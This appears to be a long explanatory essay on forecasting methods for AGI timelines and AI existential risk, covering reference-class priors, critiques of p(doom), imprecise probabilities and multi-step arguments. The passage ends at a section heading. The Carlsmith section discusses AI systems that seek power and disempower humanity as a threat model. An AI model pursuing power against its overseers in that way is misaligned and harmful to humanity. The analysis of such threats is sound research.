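In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI in the coming years.

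He starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for a similar puzzle. Suppose you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last *n* days. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely before you saw any sunrises. The probability that it rises tomorrow is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This equals the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

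For AGI, the run of identical results is the series of years without it. After 70 such years, the probability of another is 71/72. If AGI doesn't arrive that year either, the probability for the following year is 72/73, and so on up to 80/81 for the tenth year. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 71/81, the probability that all ten years pass without AGI. The probability of AGI within the next ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

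Davidson finds a serious fault in this calculation. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year. The result also depends on the unit of time. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%. After 70 years of failure the choice of unit hardly matters (counting in months gives 12.5% for the next decade), but the high early probabilities still inflate the answer.

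To remedy this, he chooses a more sensible probability for the first year. His central choice is 1 in 300, which is like assuming one success and 299 failures before the record begins. After 70 real failures, the chance for the next year is 1/370. The probability of ten more failures is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, or 369/379, so the probability of AGI within ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

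If the first-year probability is 1/*N* and *n* years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next *k* years is *k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson can also vary how quickly failures lower the estimate, but this makes little difference within the range he thinks reasonable.

A reader of Epoch AI's 2022 explainer, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, objected that a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning and called the prior useless. The reader is right that research doesn't consist of separate attempts with a constant chance of success. But we can restate the first-year probability as a belief about how long AGI takes. A first-year probability of 1 in 300 means a 25% chance of AGI within the first century of effort and a 50% chance within about three centuries, and people can argue about that without mentioning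 trials.

The formula also shows what a confident denial assumes. If "essentially no chance" means less than 1 in 10,000 over seven years, a person relying on the prior alone would need a first-year probability of about 1 in 70,000. That amounts to believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take about 70,000 years. A sceptic can start from a less extreme prior, but then needs evidence about today's systems to bring the probability down to that level.

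### The choice of reference class

Both calculations use the same 70 years of failure, but one result is nearly five times the other, only because they start from different first-year probabilities. A forecaster has to get the first-year probability from a reference class, which is the set of past cases they treat as similar. Davidson used four reference classes. The last column of the table applies the formula to his figures to give the probability of success in the ten years after 70 years of failure.

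| Reference class | First-year probability | AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/50 (optimistic) | 7.8% |
| The same | 1/300 (conservative) | 2.6% |
| The same | above 1/3,000 (lower bound) | above 0.3% |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
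| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 4.0% |

The reference classes with better data are not the most relevant ones. Davidson's best data are on mathematical conjectures, but he doubts that proving one is much like building AGI. The rate at which conjectures are proved also comes from a time before AI helped with proofs. He thinks ambitious scientific projects are the most relevant class. The 11 he lists took a median of 75 years to complete, but the list leaves out projects that failed, so he lowers his conservative estimate. For technologies that transformed society, he assumes two precedents and admits that there may be none comparable to AGI.

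A forecaster must also decide what to count and when to start counting. With a first-year probability of 1 in 300, starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.2%. The figure rises to about 3% if each year counts in proportion to its technological progress, which was very slow for most of those seven thousand years. Counting effort instead of time raises the probability, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power have grown so fast that the coming decade will contain a much larger share of all the effort than of all the years. His central estimate for 2036 was 4% counting years, 8% counting researchers' work and 15% counting computing power. After weighting the versions by intuition and setting aside some probability that AGI is impossible, he arrived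 at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

No calculation can determine which reference class is right. A person who picks one class and reports only the result, 2.6%, hides the most important judgement, which is the choice of class. Still, the exercise rules out some extreme estimates, because it is hard to find a reasonable class that makes AGI within a decade nearly certain or gives it a one-in-a-million chance. The long record of failure is also weaker evidence than it seems. It lowers the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, because anyone who expected AGI to take centuries would not be surprised by 70 years without it.

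### How evidence should change the estimate

Everyone in 2026 can look at AI systems, unlike the person in isolation. The table shows how both priors change when new evidence is more likely, or less likely, if AGI arrives within ten years than if it doesn't.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Starting from 10/81 | Starting from 10/379 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 12% | 2.6% |
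| 10 | 58% | 21% |
| 100 | 93% | 73% |

A forecaster who starts from the low prior can therefore reasonably end up above 50% if the evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 37 or more. Two people who start from these different priors but agree about the evidence will still disagree, because their odds will always differ by a factor of about five. Strong evidence in either direction makes this disagreement matter less in practice.

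The likelihood ratio is hard to judge. An AI system that helps prove a famous conjecture is what one would expect shortly before AGI, but also what one would expect if AI became superb wherever a computer can check the answer and then stalled on open-ended work, where today's models remain weaker. The ratio may therefore be smaller than the achievement suggests. Ten impressive benchmark results are also not ten independent pieces of evidence. If each had a ratio of 2, multiplying them would give 1,024, but if a single improvement in the models produced all ten, the combined ratio may be closer to 2.

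In 2021 Davidson listed two limitations that affect this step. His framework leaves out evidence about how close AI is to AGI, which some people consider the most important evidence. He also thought its near-term probabilities were too high, because the best systems of the time were far less capable than AGI. That reason for lowering them has weakened considerably since then.

### The case against probabilities of extinction

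A probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, often called p(doom), is harder to build in this way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating one and that people use "doom" to mean different things, from extinction to the collapse of civilisation. The answers vary accordingly. In a 2023 survey, the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the question gave figures from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% for a nearly identical question put to a self-selected audience at Harvard.

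The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on these probabilities. They say that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

Inductive estimates rest on past cases. A car insurer can use the accident records of similar drivers, and its estimate might change by 20% if it used a different set of records. Choosing past cases is harder for geopolitical events. A Greek exit from the euro could be classed with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Extinction caused by AI is even less like anything on record. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that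 none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting deaths caused by AI would not help either. titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there have been too few to establish a trend, and that a trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

Deductive estimates rest on a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, although nobody has seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some forecasters use guesses about the brain to estimate how much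 computing AGI needs, but Narayanan and Kapoor call those guesses far shakier than the physics of asteroids. Those estimates also don't address the question of losing control of AI.

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good record on common events, which some forecasters have in geopolitics, could be a reason to trust their other estimates, but it is little evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the one without this limit is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

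Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the random variation cancels, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand are enough. A tournament on rare events could therefore identify a forecaster who habitually overestimates their probability. The objection is weaker as a result, but it still holds, because the tournament couldn't show that skill at forecasting rare accidents or epidemics carries over to superintelligent AI.

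Agreement among estimates also adds little support if they share a source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10% across 241 models from 33 developers, with 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much of the same writing, so their agreement may only reflect what people had already guessed. More reasoning barely changed the estimates but made them less certain.

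Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids companies to release their models openly owes people an explanation, as a bettor on a horse race does not, especially when the ban harms some people much more than others. They conclude that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants the restriction. They therefore examine why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, but not why forecasters might underestimate it.

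A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty affects the claims of both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that claim needs the kind of evidence they find missing elsewhere. The objection is strong. Their principle may justify a presumption in favour of freedom, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small, and reasonable people can also reject the belief that the risk is small.

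They do not object to extinction forecasts as academic work or as an aid to companies and other private decision makers, and they accept that a person can in principle give a probability to a unique event. They also think forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or economic effects, have a role in policy. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts.

### In defence of subjective probability

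Critics of the essay have sometimes missed these exemptions. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the view that probabilities measure degrees of belief. He and Narayanan argue that governments shouldn't defer to these degrees of belief, but they don't deny that people can have them.

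The theory of subjective probability explains why it makes sense to give probabilities for one-off events. Suppose someone gives a probability of 60% to AGI by 2040 and also 60% to no AGI by 2040. That person should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by then, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Buying both costs $1.20 and returns a dollar, whatever happens. Credences that obey the rules of probability avoid such sure losses, even for an event that can happen only once. But they can still be wildly wrong, since someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 90% chance and someone who gives it 10% can both obey the rules. Under this theory, a person can therefore legitimately state a number without giving anyone else a reason to believe it.

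A better defence is that decisions involve probabilities anyway. Suppose a safety rule would cost one unit and cut the risk of a disaster by a tenth, and the disaster would cost a thousand units. On a simple cost-benefit comparison, the rule is worth having if the risk is above 1%. A government that makes this comparison and rejects the rule has in effect judged the risk to be lower, even if no official wrote the figure down. Other people can challenge that judgement more easily if the government states the figure.

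Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful to policymakers. An attached summary gives two of the reasons: probabilities make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately, and they complement other tools, such as scenario planning. The argument about tracking is convincing for AI progress, where results arrive every few months, but much weaker for extinction, because nobody would be alive afterward to check the forecasts.

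The defence shows that people may use subjective probabilities and often can't avoid them. But it doesn't address the complaint that a bare 10% looks like the output of a tested method when it is somebody's hunch. A forecaster can partly answer that complaint by explaining where the number came from, as Davidson did, and by saying how well the evidence supports it.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

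An evaluator can convey that firmness by giving a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an evaluator who is unsure about a 40% chance of inaccurate output might put it between 25% and 50%. Philosophers call such a range an imprecise probability. It describes the evaluator's beliefs given what they know, and people can interpret its endpoints by comparing them with familiar chances, such as coin flips or dice rolls.

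A range of probabilities differs from a range of dates. Toby Ord, in his essay for Forethought, puts the median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years from now. He keeps the interval wide because well-informed people disagree, and a narrow one would leave too little chance that others see more clearly than he does. This forecast is very uncertain, but it still gives one exact probability for each year. Someone with imprecise credences would give a range of probabilities instead. They might say that the chance of AGI within ten years, before any evidence about current systems, lies between the 2.6% and 12% calculated earlier. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would move that range to between 21% and 58%. Evidence can therefore widen a range in percentage points, although the ratio between the odds at its two ends stays the same.

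*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates randomness from ignorance. Lohn asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so the evidence for rolling a star has a strength of 1/6, which he calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so Plausibility is 4/6. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star.

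For AI, Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). If they have to give a single probability, it is *C*/(*C* + *N*). An expert who says 25% could mean *C* = 0.25 and *N* = 0.75, with no ignorance, or *C* = 0.001 and *N* = 0.003, with *I* = 0.996. In the second case the expert has almost no evidence in either direction, which a policymaker would want to know. In one study, a group worried about AI put the risk 250 times higher than a group of sceptics did. Lohn shows that both groups could, mathematically, have the same tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe and differ only in their evidence against it and in how much they think they don't know.

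The method has its own problems, most of which Lohn acknowledges. The result depends on what the experts mean and which rule the analyst uses to combine their views. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If they leave the rest unassigned because they don't know, the combined Belief is 32%. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a Belief of 4.2%, and another gives 3% with a Plausibility of 32%. The experts still have to put numbers on something nobody can measure, and they have less practice with Belief than with probability.

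A range of any kind leaves the decision open when the threshold for acting falls inside it. If a safety rule is worthwhile when the probability is above 1%, and the estimate runs from 0.1% to 20%, someone still has to decide how cautious to be. The range at least makes it clear that no forecaster has settled that question. Lohn's most practical suggestion, which needs no new mathematics, is that policymakers who ask an expert for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

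### Forecasts of arrival and forecasts of extinction

The criticism of inductive estimates applies only partly to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Davidson's reference classes are imperfect, but they contain real cases, and each gives some evidence of how long difficult technical projects take. The criticism is stronger for forecasts that AI will transform society, because the agricultural and industrial revolutions are about the only precedents. It applies almost fully to forecasts of extinction. A forecaster can split that risk into the chance that superintelligent AI arrives and the chance that it then destroys humanity, but a good estimate of the first doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the second.

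The criticism of deductive estimates applies to predictions of when AGI will arrive. Estimates based on the brain's computing power are forecasts of when AGI will become feasible, and a date derived from them is no more reliable than their assumptions about the brain.

The two kinds of forecast differ more clearly in how well a track record can test them. Forecasts of AGI by a given year will eventually turn out right or wrong, and forecasters can test themselves on milestones before then. Most also give probabilities well away from zero, where ordinary scoring works. But if a forecaster puts AGI within a decade at one in a thousand, an ordinary track record can't show whether their tiny probabilities are too small. The problem with rare events therefore affects confident sceptics about AGI as well as people who fear extinction.

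Vague definitions cause more trouble for forecasts of transformative AI's arrival than for forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, which forecasters gave a 96% probability. They agree with the figure but think it means little for policy, because the question defines intelligence by performance in graduate exams. Extinction is a much clearer outcome, though "doom" in its looser sense is also vague.

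Their political argument applies to forecasts on any subject and depends on how a government uses them. A ministry that plans retraining schemes because AGI might arrive by 2035 needs only a modest justification, since the schemes limit nobody's freedom and would have some value even if AGI came late. If it cited the same forecast to ban a kind of AI research, it would owe the researchers a much fuller account of where the number came from.

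## How do arguments with many steps lead to too much confidence?

A forecaster who lacks a good reference class can split a question into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. People have used this method to argue that transformative AI is very unlikely to come soon, or that the danger from it is fairly small. It lets critics see which step they disagree with, but multiplying ten moderate estimates can produce an extreme answer.

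### Multiplying conditional probabilities

If an outcome requires three events, A, B and C, its probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given". P(B | A) is the chance of B in a world where A has happened, which can be very different from the chance of B as things look today. Suppose a company can launch a product only if its prototype works and its bank lends it money. The founder gives each a 50% chance and concludes that a launch has a 25% chance. But banks prefer to lend to companies with working prototypes. If the chance of a loan is 90% if the prototype works and 10% if it doesn't, a loan still has a 50% chance overall, but a launch has a 45% chance.

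The equation is always correct, but an estimate goes wrong when someone uses an event's probability as of today instead of its probability given that the earlier events have happened, or when the outcome could happen without one of the events. Small errors also build up. If the right figure for each of ten steps is 85% and a forecaster says 70%, the final estimate is 2.8% instead of 20%.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

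Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with several high finishes in forecasting competitions. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to mean $25 an hour and required the systems to be in large-scale use by 2043. An AI as intelligent as a person but too expensive to replace one would not count.

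| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| The cost of running it falls below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
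| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The lowest figure comes from a comparison with the brain, which they estimated performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need computing power within four orders of magnitude of that. They estimated that computer hardware was then about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected it to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years.

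The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Ten steps at 60% each give a combined probability of 0.6%, and ten at 80% give 10.7%. Halving the chance of failure at every step in the table, so that 60% becomes 80% and 16% becomes 58%, raises the result from 0.4% to 12%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that almost any framework with ten factors will produce low odds. They argued that theirs was fair because every step was necessary and they had conditioned each one on those before it. For example, their 46% for chips and power was much higher than what they would have given without assuming that AGI was on its way.

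### The ten steps in 2026

The forecast has 16 years left to run, but some of its steps already look more likely. AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, as A News reported in November, and the best models write software and operate computers, so a 60% chance for the algorithms now seems low. It shouldn't be close to 100%, because models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. The cost estimate also looks too pessimistic. Models now do some professional work on hardware only a few years newer than that of 2023, which suggests that the brain is a poor guide to how much computing such work needs. The boom in data centre construction also makes a massive expansion of chips and power more plausible.

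The evidence has less bearing on whether AI can learn quickly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that AI succeeded at chess and Go because a computer can play millions of games and score each one immediately. Computers can also check proofs and programs, but learning to drive or to run a company takes slow feedback from the real world. Success in mathematics doesn't show that AI can learn these skills without that feedback, or that anyone can build cheap robots.

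OpenAI's two short pauses in 2026 are a small example of AI causing a delay. No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI since 2023. But if the risk of war is the same every year, having 16 years left instead of 20 raises the chance that war won't derail AI only from the table's 70% to about 75%.

Suppose a reader gives 90% to the algorithms, 40% to the cost and 70% to chips and power, and leaves the other estimates unchanged. The product is then 2.3%. Even if all three steps were certain, it would be only 9%. New evidence about AI can therefore raise the estimate several-fold without making transformative AGI by 2043 likely, so the conclusion depends a good deal on whether the list of steps is right.

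### Steps that make up for one another

In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required too many things to happen together. He compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average. That chance is one half, but requiring each quantity to be above its own average lowers it to 1 in 32.

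Success at one step can make up for failure at another. More efficient algorithms need fewer chips, and a very capable AI can get useful work out of mediocre robots. Sanders replied that the paper had allowed for this by averaging over a wide range of computing needs. Christiano conceded that its cost estimate had considered software much better than the brain, but he then found it hard to see what the separate figure for algorithms was supposed to measure.

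He also objected to multiplying by the chance of avoiding a war, because a war would delay AGI without making it impossible. Sanders answered that the figures already reflected this. For example, the 5% risk in the table for a severe depression comes from a chance of about 10% that one happens and a 50% chance that it would push AGI past 2043. That answers Christiano's point, but another participant noticed that a war over Taiwan might speed AI up, and the table has no row for that.

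Sanders said that the small product came from uncertainty, and that Christiano was the one making confident claims. Sanders would be right if every step were necessary and hard to influence. But if AI speeds up research, it improves algorithms, chips and robots at the same time, and the later probabilities should rise steeply once the earlier steps have succeeded. Sanders suggested that they mainly disagreed about the speed of this feedback, and Christiano agreed.

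### Carlsmith's six premises

The same method can make a danger look small. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070. He focused on systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could gain from power over people.

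| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
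| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith thought he should add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six. When he tried pessimistic and optimistic values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

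He had two general doubts about his own argument. It relied on a detailed picture of the future, and such pictures usually turn out to be wrong. He also knew that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. The first doubt suggests that his estimate was too high, and the second probably does too, although he said only that it would distort his thinking.

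### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, thinks that such estimates tend to be too low, and he named the mistake behind them the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example, which Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), was the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages using his original view of Trump, instead of imagining what he would believe about Trump and the voters after seeing Trump survive the early stages.

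People are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability, because 95% sounds immodest, so adding steps lowers the product even when the added steps are nearly certain. A list of steps also usually describes only one route to the outcome and leaves out the others.

Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky on why they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, made these objections in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He pointed out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each of *n* steps about 50%, so the final estimate will be near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it mainly reflected the number of steps.

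Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a three-premise version. He gave the premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for the six-premise version multiplied to only 69%, and he suspected that he had fallen into the fallacy himself.

Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a list of ways for humanity to avoid disaster, which gave a 95% chance of survival. Soares thought this didn't help, because the estimated probability of an outcome tends to be higher when any one item on a list is enough to produce it, just as it tends to be lower when every item is necessary. He suggested instead making survival depend on several conditions that must all hold, such as humanity having at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turning out to be fairly easy, and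 researchers handling it competently. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares didn't hold those figures, but they show that similarly moderate guesses can put the risk at 5% or 77.5%, depending on how the argument is set up.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland similarly worried that Carlsmith had asked how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when the better aim is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If humanity survived until 2070 with dangerous systems still around, it would have achieved the first but not the second.

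Carlsmith mainly replied that some claims do require many things to happen. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them deserves a tiny probability, and multiplying is the right way to find it. He thought that disaster from AI requires at least three separate things: the systems arrive, controlling them is hard, and people fail. He also denied that humanity needs all three of Soares's conditions, since it might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. This last point is a good one, but Soares and Yudkowsky make the same objection to long arguments in general, that helpful conditions are not always necessary.

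Soares was most persuasive about conditioning. He thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to take over completely. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking of revising his fifth premise. Raising the probability of that premise alone from 40% to 70% brings the overall estimate to 9%. Carlsmith has the better case on missing routes, because nearly every story of AI taking power includes most of his premises, and he doubted that the exceptions made up more than half of the risk.

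Kaufman questioned whether the method deserves its bad reputation. Businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the share who complete each step, and this works better than guessing the total. But a business has data on thousands of visitors, including what people who reached one page did on the next. A forecaster has to imagine worlds in which AGI algorithms already exist, because nobody has data on them.

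### Long lists of alternatives

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability in the same way. If AI could cause a disaster in ten independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. At 2% each, it is 18%. Few people have a clear sense of the difference between a 2% risk and a 10% one, and an author can always raise the total by thinking of another route.

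The routes are rarely independent either. If all ten depend on a single fact, such as whether engineers can control highly capable systems, they will mostly succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where one 10% chance decides all ten, the probability that at least one succeeds is still 10%.

The recent personal estimate in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* shows how unstable the results can be. Its first version put probabilities on 11 claims and arrived at about 37.5%. That seemed too high to the author, who applied several corrections for bias and for factors outside the model, and ended with 3.38%. A year later the figure was 17.42%, though nothing in the exercise justified two decimal places. The corrections in the first version had cut the odds by a factor of 17, so the final number depended at least as much on them as on the 11 claims.

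### The chance that the argument is wrong

People can also become overconfident by trusting one argument that seems unanswerable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to correct for this. Let *X* be an event and *A* the statement that a particular argument about it is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*)

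By the definition of conditional probability, each term is a product:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

An argument gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. To get P(*X*), a reader also needs the probability that the argument is flawed and the probability of the event if it is.

Suppose that, if an argument is sound, AGI has a 99.9% chance of arriving by some date. A reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case they would put the chance of AGI by that date at 50%. Their overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 95%. The chance that AGI does not arrive by that date rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20, even though the reader still thinks the argument is probably right.

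| Chance of a flaw | Total if the fallback is 90% | If it is 50% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 98.9% | 94.9% | 90.9% |
| 30% | 96.9% | 84.9% | 72.9% |

The fallback is the probability a reader would assign based on other evidence, such as base rates or different arguments. It is above zero because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For instance, if the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's argument is false, superintelligence might still arrive by some slower process.

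Ord and colleagues were concerned with tiny risks, where the effect is greatest. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning behind this figure is wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in that case, the risk is one in a trillion. That is still tiny, but at least 10²⁸ times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong.

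Doubt about an argument could in principle raise or lower a probability. Ord and colleagues explain that it raises a figure near zero, because almost any estimate used if the argument fails would be higher, and lowers a figure near one for the opposite reason. The correction therefore applies to confident sceptics as much as to confident believers.

The same point applies to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The contest's judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%, so we can use 25% as the estimate if the ten-step framework is flawed. A 10% chance of such a flaw raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 2.9%. To keep it below the 1% in their title, a reader would have to be almost 98% sure that the framework is sound. After Christiano's criticisms, that seems far too confident, even for someone who accepts most of the individual estimates.

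### Estimating the chance of a flaw

An argument can't fully account for the chance that it is itself wrong, so that chance has to be estimated from other evidence. Ord and colleagues looked at how often scientists get things wrong. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. One analysis suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. These are lower bounds on the rate of serious error, because many papers with serious errors are never retracted.

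Simple slips are more common. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Not all such errors matter, and Ord and colleagues count an argument as flawed only if it isn't accurate enough for its purpose.

They recommend checking the theory, the model and the calculations separately. The chance that an argument is sound is then

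P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

In a brain-based forecast of AGI, the theory is that AGI needs about as much computing as a brain does. The model turns that amount into a cost and a date, and the calculations are the arithmetic or computer code. Critics later found mistakes of this last kind in the forecast behind *AI 2027*. If a reader gives the three parts a 70%, 80% and 95% chance of being right, the argument has a 53% chance of being sound. But that figure is also a product of guesses. A hostile reader could make almost any argument look unreliable by dividing its theory into five assumptions and multiplying their probabilities, so the method needs the same care as the forecasts it corrects.

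Retraction rates probably understate how often arguments about AI are wrong, because most of these arguments deal with something that has never happened and many appear in essays that no journal has checked. A better guide is how often earlier arguments of the same kind turned out to be wrong when they seemed equally convincing. Forecasters can also look at how often they have changed their own minds. Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled in 13 months, which suggests that anyone who relied on the first version should have allowed for a substantial chance of error.

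A second argument can reduce the problem. If two arguments each give a claim a 99.9% probability, and each has an independent 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. If the claim is 99.9% likely when at least one argument holds and 50% likely when neither does, its overall probability is 99.4%, compared with about 95% with only one argument. In practice, the flaws are often connected. Two forecasts of AGI by 2030 that both assume rapid growth in computing power will both fail if that growth stops, so the second adds much less support than it seems to.

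## How well do trend lines support a date?

A forecaster can measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend line, instead of multiplying the probabilities of many steps. Kurzweil drew such curves across all of history, while most current forecasts use a few years of test results. The forecaster chooses a measure, estimates how quickly it doubles and decides what level would count as the predicted event. These choices can move the date by years, as changes to the *AI 2027* forecasts show.

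### From a measurement to a date

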